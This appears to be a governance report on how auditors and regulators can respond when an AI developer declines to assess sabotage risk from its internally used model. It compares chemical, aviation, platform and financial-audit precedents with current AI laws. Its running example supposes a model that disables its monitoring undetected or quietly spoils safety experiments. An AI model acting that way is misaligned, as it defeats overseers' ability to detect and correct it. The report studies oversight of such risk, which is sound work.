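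Still, if 31% of the 1,814 dossiers were adequate, that is about 560, or eight times the number of final reports that EUbusiness counted under the old system. A company's dossier may be less thorough than a full official assessment, so the comparison somewhat overstates REACH's advantage. Even so, moving the burden to companies greatly increased the amount of assessment, though much of it was of doubtful quality.

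Companies wrote these dossiers because they can't sell a substance under REACH without registering it, a rule known as "no data, no market". An auditor's finding that a developer refused to assess its risks has no such force unless a law or a contract gives it some. The developer in the sabotage example can read the finding and keep using the model. The REACH example therefore supports making developers responsible for their own assessments when somebody can stop them from going ahead without one, but much less when the only consequence is a critical report.

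### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe, a danger that design changes had introduced decades earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the aircraft's safety case had not led anyone to deal with that danger.

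The Ministry of Defence had left most of the safety case to BAE Systems, which had inherited the role of the aircraft's manufacturer. In the review's executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard was among these. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone, and the ministry's project team, which Haddon-Cave wrote had "outsourced its thinking", failed to read the reports carefully.

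Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that none of the personnel or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped draw up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. His review recommended that the military write its safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including this one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

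Haddon-Cave had heard similar complaints from the railways. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". A report that Lord Cullen commissioned said employees who helped produce a safety case would feel ownership of it and be more committed to its arguments. These are experienced people's opinions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with what went wrong at the Nimrod's base.

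The Nimrod case is good evidence that an assessment can fail when the people closest to the risk have no part in it. It is weaker evidence against using an independent auditor, since BAE was a paid supplier with an interest in a reassuring answer. The ministry's own team also did the final phase of the work and wrongly classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable", so doing the assessment in-house did not ensure that it was done well. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was the nearest counterpart to an auditor, and it approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. QinetiQ would have served the crews better by doing more work of its own.

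Haddon-Cave's criticisms also apply to auditors who only report a refusal. He complained that auditors of safety cases tended to look at process instead of substance, and that organisations often wrote safety cases merely to comply. Secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of them. A developer that received an adverse finding for its missing assessment could respond in the same way, by producing a document that satisfies next year's auditor but that its engineers never read and its management owns only in name.

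An outside auditor can involve the developer's staff even when management doesn't take part. In the sabotage example, the auditor could ask the engineers who maintain the monitoring how an attempt might evade it, then ask them to criticize its draft conclusions. The engineers would learn the auditor's reasoning and could correct its mistakes. Management could still ignore the result, but it would be ignoring its own engineers as well as the auditor.

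### Whether an outside assessment can shame a developer

Those who want the auditor to assess the risks itself can reply that publishing its assessment may shame a developer more than reporting the refusal. The company can call a missing assessment a delay or a disagreement about methods. But if the auditor reports that the model could disable the monitoring without anyone noticing, journalists, employees and customers will understand the danger at once. To dispute that finding, the company would have to produce the assessment it had declined to make.

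Outside findings have prompted work of this kind. Anthropic revised its 2025 sabotage report after METR's questions, and promised its own analysis after METR later studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. But Anthropic had invited METR in and already published risk reports, so its response is weak evidence of how a developer that refuses would act. The pollution trial in Gujarat included less willing firms, and plants there cut their emissions once auditors measured them honestly. However, a regulator backed those readings, so the plants risked penalties as well as embarrassment.

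Campaigners on chemicals also combined public embarrassment with calls for enforcement. According to the Food Packaging Forum, the European Environmental Bureau wanted more transparency through "naming, shaming or praising" of companies' dossiers, and the immediate withdrawal of registrations that broke the rules.

Shame also works better when readers can compare companies. Buck thinks that an assessor who mainly wants to press developers to behave better should make comparison easy, but that this gives developers more to lose by sharing private information. If an auditor embarrassed one developer in a league table, the others might share less.

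The effect of an outside assessment also depends on its result. Suppose the auditor examines two developers that refused to assess their own risks, and finds a risk of 2 at one and 9 at the other. The developer at 9 gets the publicity it feared. The developer at 2 gets a good report from an independent body, and may conclude that refusing was sensible. Both would have received the same finding if the auditor had only recorded their refusals. If the aim is to reduce the danger this year, the developer at 9 matters more, and the outside assessment puts the pressure on it. But the developer at 2 was using its model without knowing that the risk was low, and its next model may be more dangerous.

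## What current laws provide when the assessment is missing

An auditor working under a statute has less freedom than one working under a contract, because the statute sets what the audit report must cover and sometimes who may assess the risks in the developer's place. The laws and proposals below differ on whether a developer must assess its risks, what an auditor must do if the developer has not, and whether anyone else may make the assessment.

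### Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The law covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

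The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This includes the risk that a model gets around oversight, which is close to the sabotage example.

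However, the Act requires a developer to describe an approach and then follow it, not to assess a particular model by a particular date, so much depends on how the developer words its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to a sabotage assessment before any model is used inside the company, declining to make one breaks the law. A developer that has committed only to consider internal risks where appropriate can argue that it did so. A framework that left out internal use would plainly not meet the Act's requirements.

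A developer could also claim that sabotage falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, although it would need some assessment of the risk to know that. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as evade its developer's control. A model that weakens the software monitoring it could fit this definition, but one that quietly spoils safety experiments might not, at least until a later model causes an accident that those experiments should have prevented.

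Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Read literally, "any" means that a developer that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarise and does not breach this duty. The public report that developers must issue with a new model would not reveal the gap either, because it is due only when the developer makes the model available to others.

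The auditor is therefore the most likely to bring the omission to light. It must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains these duties. It must also describe each material deviation, explain it and its rationale, and recommend improvements where it can. In the sabotage example, the auditor would report that the framework called for an assessment, that management made none, and why. The rationale helps a reader distinguish a developer that thinks the methods are unreliable from one that did not want to spend the money.

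The Act does not use the accountants' terms for a qualified or adverse conclusion. An auditor could presumably find substantial compliance apart from one deviation, which would resemble a qualified conclusion, or find that the developer had not substantially complied. The Act gives no test for choosing between them, but it requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so an auditor could ask, as accountants do, whether the omission affects the whole.

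The Act does not require the auditor to estimate the risk or forbid it from doing so. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so it could say that a company relying on an unassessed model has a weakness in its risk management. It has a right to see "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. The auditor in the sabotage example has both only because the developer agreed to them. An auditor relying on the Illinois law alone might not be able to make a sound assessment.

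Under the independence rules, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The Act does not expressly ban auditors from checking their own earlier work, so an auditor that wrote a developer's assessment one year could apparently audit the developer's compliance the next, subject to its professional standards.

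TechNet, a trade group, told a committee in May 2026 that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. A legislator had complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could conduct audits, and the final text requires demonstrated competence and access to technical experts. TechNet's objection still applies when an auditor must decide whether a weak assessment is good enough, but it is much weaker when management admits that no assessment exists.

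The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days and send that version to the agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published finding may worry management more than the fine. A developer that also claimed to be following its framework could face a separate penalty for a materially false statement.

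Under the Act, the state can penalise a developer that declines to assess its risks, but it cannot make the assessment itself or appoint someone else to do so. The developer can hire a third party to help assess the risk, but if it pays the penalty and still declines, the law provides no substitute assessment.

### California

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois took most of its law's definitions and structure from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 likewise requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers internal use, follow it, and send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under SB 53 too, a developer that refuses to make an assessment it promised in its framework violates the law and faces a penalty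 of up to $1 million.

SB 53 does not require an audit. Illinois does, but California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Nobody outside the company has a duty to look for the missing assessment, and the state might learn that it is missing only from an employee or by noticing that no summaries had arrived. If the developer in the example hired an auditor voluntarily, SB 53 would provide a criterion for the audit but would not specify what the auditor should report.

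In the autumn of 2026, California's governor signed two laws on evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 directly addresses the self-review threat by barring auditors from evaluating their own prior work. It does not seem to stop an auditor from making a first assessment of sabotage risk, but an auditor that does so would probably have to give up auditing any document the developer later bases on that assessment.

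An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have had the attorney general approve independent private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. This protection gives a willing developer a reason to submit to outside judgement, but it does little about a developer that has declined to examine a risk and is using the model only inside the company, where few customers might sue it.

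The governor's expert group on placing evaluators inside the leading companies was due to report in November 2026. Evaluators with permanent access could notice a missing assessment long before an annual auditor would, but access alone would not determine whether they should write it themselves.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American answer is in a bill that Congress has not passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill would give separate outside bodies two jobs that the Illinois law leaves to a single auditor or to nobody. One body would check whether a developer followed its framework, and the other would judge whether the developer's protections against catastrophe were good enough.

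The bill would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses whether each model has dangerous capabilities, and how it uses the results to decide whether to use the model internally. As in Illinois, the developer would also have to report quarterly. It would send the Commerce Department a summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use, whereas the state laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that had assessed nothing could not comply with the bill. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a developer that failed to comply for three months could owe about $90 million.

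The first outside body is a compliance auditor, which large developers would hire every year. Its report would cover almost the same things as the Illinois auditor's, including substantial compliance, material deviations and their rationale. The bill gives this auditor access to personnel and systems as well as documents, which would make it much easier to establish whether an assessment exists. But the federal auditor would check only compliance with the developer's framework, while the Illinois auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the law. If the framework were vague about internal use, a developer could pass the federal audit while breaching its duty to send quarterly summaries.

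The second body is an independent verification organisation, or IVO, which the Commerce Department would license. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would need one. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill expressly extends this assessment to internal use.

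The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An IVO cannot apply this test without some view of how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be. In the sabotage example, it could record management's failure to assess the risk as a deficiency and recommend that management assess it. But it would still have to say whether the safeguards were adequate, which would require doing much of the missing assessment itself, and that is close to what accountants call a direct engagement.

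The bill therefore comes closer than any other American text to requiring both answers at once. It sets a standard but no numerical limit, which leaves the IVO to decide how much risk of sabotage a model's benefits, such as faster research, could justify. The Commerce Department could narrow this discretion through its rules on minimum requirements for assessments, which it would have to write within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

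An IVO would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time. Simultaneous delivery would prevent the developer from delaying or negotiating the report before an official saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its access.

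These arrangements give the IVO good reasons to be frank about a missing assessment. The department would revoke the IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the bill would also make IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove a pressure that helps keep financial auditors careful.

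The self-review threat is harder to avoid. An IVO would recommend corrective actions, judge the developer's response to them, and assess the developer again within six months. By then it could be examining controls it had largely designed. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest but concentrates on independence from the AI industry, and has no specific provision on an IVO's earlier work for the same developer. It also does not require the compliance auditor and the IVO to be different organisations.

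The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could order an extra assessment to validate earlier findings, check whether the developer had carried out corrective actions, or follow up on a significant change in risk. This would let the department get a second opinion on an IVO's work.

The secretary of commerce could also suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department had published methods for judging such a risk, the secretary would first have to use them to prepare a technical assessment, though a temporary order of up to 45 days could come before it. The secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence at a hearing, so a developer's refusal to assess its model would not be enough to stop the model. The government would need some positive evidence of danger, perhaps from an IVO, which would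 have to refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

All of this is still a proposal, and it is changing. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version, but not its full text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, which is close to the work the model does in the sabotage example.

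The revision also matters for Illinois. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including outside audits. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Under the November outline, state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would remain in force. An Illinois auditor's duty to report every deviation might therefore continue under a federal law or end before the first audit, depending on which version Congress adopts.

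The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November with a Republican colleague, would instead have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats and would begin only when a developer planned to release a model, so it would miss a model that sabotages its developer from the inside.

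The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that declined to assess sabotage would break a promise, and its auditor could say so if the audit contract allowed it. No court could order the developer to produce the assessment, and the accord gives no official the power to conduct one.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act states the developer's duty more directly. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since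 August 2026. A provider that declines to assess a systemic risk is in breach even if its own framework does not require the assessment, and can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the developer in the sabotage example, because its duties generally apply to models placed on the EU market. The Act's introductory text exempts models used for purely internal processes, under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act also excludes models used before release only for research and development. A developer using an unreleased model to write code and maintain monitoring software could argue that this exclusion applies. The Commission could answer that a model doing so much of the company's ordinary work is no longer a research prototype.

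The EU AI Act does not require an annual audit of a provider's risk assessment. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

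These evaluators supply evidence for the signatory's assessment, but the signatory must still analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. If it refused, the evaluators' test results would remain useful, but the Code does not require the evaluators to turn them into an overall judgement. A provider that hasn't signed the Code must show some other way of complying, so not signing does not entitle it to skip the assessment.

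Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the information it requested from the provider is not enough to judge whether the provider complies. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider for refusing access.

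A developer that declines to assess its own risks fits the first situation well. The AI Office would ask for the assessment and, if it received nothing adequate, could have its own experts evaluate the model. Their evaluation would not count as the provider's assessment, and the provider would remain in breach of Article 55 until it made one. If the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

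Article 92 is probably the clearest legal answer to a missing assessment. The experts who make the substitute assessment work for the regulator, so the developer's management can't choose lenient ones or end their contract. The developer gains little by refusing to assess its own risks, since it loses control of the assessment and still has to produce its own. However, Article 92 covers evaluations of models, and much of the sabotage risk comes from how the developer uses its model. The AI Office can ask for information about internal safeguards, but it would rely more on the developer's answers there than when testing the model. The power is also discretionary, so the AI Office may not use it if it has more urgent work.

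### How Digital Services Act auditors report a failed duty

There is more experience with outside auditors and missing assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), although it concerns online platforms and not AI developers as such. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Each year, an independent auditor checks whether they have met these and their other duties under the law.

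The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This is stricter than financial auditing, where a serious but contained failure leads to a qualified opinion. A platform's compliance with other duties therefore can't hide a missing risk assessment, but a reader who sees only the overall opinion can't tell whether the platform ignored its main risks or made a smaller mistake. An auditor that can't reach an opinion must explain why, which serves the purpose of a disclaimer.

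Suppose a platform launches a feature with a critical impact and assesses it only two months later. The auditor has to check whether the assessment came before the launch, so it should give a negative conclusion on that duty, even if the late assessment is excellent, and recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the measures or why it will not. The auditor does not have to calculate how dangerous the feature was at any point in this process.

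The independence rules also discourage the auditor from writing the missing assessment. A DSA auditor must not have provided the platform with non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to provide them for 12 months afterwards. Writing the platform's risk assessment would almost certainly count as such a service. The auditor can run its own tests, but only as evidence for judging the platform's work.

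The Commission has investigative powers that the auditor lacks. It can order a platform to explain its algorithms and give access to its data, and it can appoint outside experts to help. It can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission is among the readers of a DSA audit report, so it can act on any failed duty the auditor reports.

### What regulators did about three missing or weak assessments

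In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have completed before the launch and did not receive it by the deadline. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings, threatened fines and announced that it intended to suspend the programme. It was particularly concerned about addiction among children.

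TikTok then submitted a risk assessment and suspended the rewards itself. In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission accepted a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently. TikTok's late assessment was the only formal one. The Commission did not have to estimate how addictive the rewards were, because the missing assessment and the Commission's own stated concerns were enough to justify acting. An annual audit could not have done this in time, since the whole affair lasted about four months.

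The Commission's case on Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, also involves a missing assessment. In January 2026, after users had generated sexualised images of real people with Grok, the Commission opened proceedings against X to examine whether it had assessed and mitigated the risks of Grok's features, and whether it had sent the Commission the special risk report due before their launch. Opening proceedings doesn't establish that X broke the law. The Commission treated writing the report as X's responsibility, and used its own investigation to examine X's conduct and the harm that seemed to have followed.

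In the third case, the company had done an assessment, but the regulator thought it inadequate. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot inside the Snapchat app, to paying users in February 2023 and to everyone that April. Under UK data protection law, a company must assess the risks to people's privacy before it processes their data in ways likely to be highly risky. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, provisionally found that Snap's assessment did not deal adequately with the risks, especially to children aged 13 to 17. It issued a preliminary notice warning that it might order Snap to stop processing British users' data for My AI.

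Snap carried out a more thorough assessment and showed the ICO what safeguards it had put in place. In May 2024 the ICO closed the investigation, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law. Snap did both assessments itself, and the ICO acted much like a reviewer, explaining what was wrong with the first and checking the second. My AI remained available throughout, so people used it for more than a year before the ICO was satisfied that Snap had properly assessed its risks.

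In the two closed cases, the regulator got the assessment from the company, apparently because the company faced having to stop the product. This is consistent with experience under REACH, the EU's chemicals law. The auditor in the sabotage example cannot stop anything, so its report would have the same effect only if a regulator acted on it. The cases also involved products with millions of users, and outsiders could see the harms. A regulator might never have heard of TikTok Lite if TikTok had used it only inside the company.

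| Regime | Must the developer assess? | What must an auditor do if it has not? | May anyone else make the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, to the extent that its required framework commits it to | Report on substantial compliance and describe each material deviation, with its rationale | A third party may help the developer; the state has no power to make one |
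| California SB 53, with AB 1405 | Yes, on similar terms to Illinois | SB 53 requires no audit; AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own prior work | A third party may help the developer; SB 53 provides no official substitute |
| FRONTIER Act (bill as introduced) | Yes, including a quarterly summary of an assessment of internal use | The compliance auditor reports deviations from the framework; the IVO judges whether safeguards are adequate | In effect the IVO, for very large developers; the secretary of commerce for an imminent risk |
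| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No official power |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk, though purely internal use is disputable | No audit required; evaluators under the Code of Practice supply tests | Yes, the AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year and before critical new features | Give a negative conclusion on that duty and recommend measures | The Commission can investigate with outside experts, but the platform still owes its own |
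| UK data protection law | Yes, before high-risk use of personal data | No audit required | The regulator can review the assessment, but the company must make it |

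## Arrangements between the two answers

An auditor that finds no assessment of sabotage risk can combine parts of both answers. It can estimate the risk privately, as evidence for its conclusion, or publish an estimate alongside an adverse conclusion on whether the developer met its duty. Regulators and lawmakers can have one outside body make the assessment and another audit it, or forbid a developer from using a model it has not assessed. These four arrangements differ in how well they protect the auditor's independence, how much readers learn, and how much pressure they put on the developer to assess the risk itself.

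### An estimate the auditor keeps as evidence

Company accounts contain many figures that nobody can observe directly, such as the loans a bank will fail to recover or the cost of a pending lawsuit. Management has to estimate them, and the auditor has to judge whether the estimates are reasonable. The international standard for this work is ISA 540 (Revised), which the IAASB issued in 2018. AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) reproduces the international text.

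The auditor can test an estimate by looking at later events, such as what the company's stock sold for, or by examining management's method, assumptions and data. It can also develop its own figure or range and compare it with management's. To do this, it may build its own model, change the assumptions in management's model or hire a specialist.

ISA 540 also covers cases where management has not properly addressed the uncertainty in its estimate. The auditor first asks management to do more, for example by trying other assumptions. If the response is inadequate, the auditor must develop its own figure or range "to the extent practicable" and consider whether the failure reveals a weakness in the company's internal controls. The IAASB's flowchart *ISA 540 (Revised)* sets out the same steps. Financial auditors therefore already do some of the analysis that management has neglected, and they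 also treat the neglect as a possible finding.

When deciding whether making its own estimate is practicable, the auditor may have to consider the independence rules against taking on management's responsibilities. If making the estimate is not practicable, the auditor considers how that affects its opinion.

The standard also defines the auditor's figure as one the auditor develops to evaluate management's, and in the sabotage example management has none. The auditor could still test the claim that management's conduct implies. Suppose the framework allows internal use only if the chance of serious sabotage is below 1% a year, and the developer publicly states that it complies. By using the model internally, the developer implies that the chance is below 1%. If the auditor estimates the chance at 2% to 10%, the developer has broken the limit. If the estimate is 0.1% to 0.5%, the developer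 has kept to the limit but still failed to make the assessment. If the estimate is 0.5% to 5%, the auditor can't tell whether the risk is within the limit.

Under ISA 540, a range may include only amounts that the evidence supports and the auditor considers reasonable, so the auditor needs evidence for both ends. It could not put the lower end at 0.1% just because nobody had caught the model misbehaving. It would need stronger evidence, such as tests in which the monitors caught nearly every planted act of sabotage.

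Ranges in financial audits can still be very wide, especially in banking and insurance. Under the standard, a wide range is acceptable, but it makes management's explanation of the uncertainty to readers more important. A developer that has not assessed its own risks has published no such explanation, so if the auditor kept a wide range to itself, readers would not learn how uncertain the risks are.

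In the sabotage example, the auditor would publish its conclusion on the developer's claim and keep the range in its working papers. The developer would be responsible for the claim and the auditor for the conclusion. This protects independence well, because the auditor has no published estimate to defend. But readers learn little about the risk, and the developer faces little more pressure than an ordinary compliance finding would create.

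In the second year, the auditor could use its old range as a private benchmark for the developer's first assessment, though the range might still anchor its judgement. ISA 540 requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out. That review would help less here than in accounting, because a year without sabotage would be the most likely result even if the true chance of sabotage were 10% a year.

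### A report in two parts

The auditor could instead publish its own risk estimate in a separate part of the report, after concluding that the developer failed in its duty to assess. The first part might read: "The developer's framework required it to assess sabotage risk before internal use, and it made no such assessment. In our opinion, the developer did not comply with this requirement."

The second part might read: "This is our own estimate, not the developer's assessment, and it does not satisfy the developer's duty to assess its own risks. Based on the evidence we had on 1 March, we estimate a 0.5% to 4% chance that the model seriously sabotages the developer's work in the next six months. The estimate lapses if the developer changes the model or gives it access to more systems."

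The limits on the estimate matter because an AI developer can change its systems quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The sample wording does this for the model and its access, but the auditor would also need a way to learn of such changes, such as requiring the developer to report them.

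The sentence about the developer's duty needs support from the contract or the law. Otherwise, the developer could attach the estimate to its own risk report and claim to have complied. The contract could forbid this, much as US auditing rules once barred management from basing its assessment of controls on the auditor's tests. The developer's management could still learn from the estimate, but would have to show its own reasoning the following year.

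Readers learn more from this report than from either answer alone, because they can see both the breach and the likely danger. Many will look first at the risk estimate, though, and a low one could make the breach look like a formality. The auditor should put the adverse conclusion first, repeat it in any summary and avoid merging the two parts into an overall rating.

The report also puts more pressure on a developer whose model is dangerous, without excusing one whose model turns out to be safe. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors before publication, without unduly influencing the conclusions. A developer that disputed the range would have to explain why, and so begin reasoning about the risks it had declined to assess. It could also deny the auditor access the next year, though a multi-year contract would make that harder.

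The developer is responsible for the missing assessment and for its use of the model, and the auditor is responsible for the estimate. The second-year problem is worse than with a private estimate because the auditor has publicly committed to a range. If the developer writes its own assessment and estimates the risk at 0.1%, the auditor may find fault with it partly because it differs from the published range, so a different auditor should check it. If the developer refuses again, the original auditor can report the new breach without a conflict of interest, but another evaluator would be better placed to make the new estimate.

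### One body assesses and another audits

An outside specialist could assess the risks, and the auditor could check that assessment. The auditor would then be doing ordinary attestation, with no estimate of its own to defend. Readers would also get a second opinion, which they lack when the auditor assesses the risks alone.

The effect of using a specialist depends on who appoints them. Under ISA 540, an auditor that hires a specialist to build a model is developing its own estimate, so it would still be checking its own work. If management hires the specialist and uses the specialist's assumptions, they become management's assumptions. That would make the developer responsible for the reasoning, but a developer reluctant to examine sabotage could choose a lenient specialist. Having a regulator appoint the specialist avoids both problems.

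Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, UK financial regulators can require a firm to provide a report by an outside expert, known as a skilled person, or appoint the expert themselves. If the firm makes the appointment, the regulator must nominate or approve the expert. The firm and its relevant service providers must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so.

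Section 166A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* is closer to the case of a missing assessment. It lets the regulator have a skilled person collect certain information and keep it up to date when the regulator considers that a firm has broken a rule requiring the firm to do so. With the regulator's approval, people can give the skilled person relevant information even if a contract requires them to keep it confidential. Section 166A covers only collecting and updating information, so an AI law modelled on it would also have to cover judging the risk.

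Reports under section 166 can already include such judgements. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators with the power, says in *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons* that it may use these reports to "identify, assess and measure risks". When it weighs the cost, it considers whether the firm should reasonably have done the work itself, and whether a firm that appears to have broken the rules is "unable or unwilling" to review and remedy the problem. Both considerations would apply to the developer in the sabotage example.

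The FCA also checks whether a proposed reviewer might have to question its own earlier work. But it may still appoint the firm's existing auditor if that would be cost-effective. An AI regulator should not allow this for catastrophic risks, because the same body would then be both assessor and auditor.

The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* records 31 uses of the power that year, including 12 reviews of financial crime and eight of controls and risk management. The FCA set the scope of every review, and the firms paid. The firm appointed the reviewer in 26 cases and the FCA did so in five. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* records eight more reviews commissioned between April and June 2026, none of which the FCA contracted for directly.

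The FCA usually lets the firm choose its reviewer, subject to approval. That reviewer normally reports through the firm, which can usually comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. This may work well enough with a cooperative firm, but if an AI developer has refused to assess a risk, the regulator should appoint the assessor and receive the report directly.

The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, or about £2.5 million each. The cost varies widely. Three reviews in the insurance sector cost about £625,000 in total, according to FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. The Illinois law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so an average review would cost any of them less than 1% of that revenue. A sabotage assessment could cost more, and the developer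 would also have to pay the auditor that checked it.

Finding enough experts would be harder than finding the money, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and each assessment can take them months. If the assessor and the auditor needed the same specialists, they could cover far fewer developers. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit, suggest a partial solution. Examining a model's capabilities takes scarce AI safety specialists, but ordinary IT and security auditors have many of the skills needed to examine access controls, logging and incident response. Specialists could therefore assess the model while an established audit firm checked the records and controls behind the assessment. The firm would still need a few AI experts, since an auditor without them might notice a gap in the logs but accept an unsound threat model.

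In the sabotage example, the original auditor would report that the assessment was missing, the regulator would appoint a specialist to produce one, and the auditor would then check it. The specialist would be responsible for the assessment, the auditor for its conclusion and the developer for the model. Section 166 provides for a report to the regulator but does not require publication, so an AI law would need its own rule for the public to see even a redacted version.

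In the second year, the regulator could order the developer to write its own assessment, with the specialist's report as a starting point for questions. The auditor would have only its earlier approval to defend. The developer would already be under considerable pressure, having paid for work it did not control and attracted the regulator's attention. But some companies might gladly pay to avoid the task, so the penalty for refusing should still apply after the specialist has finished.

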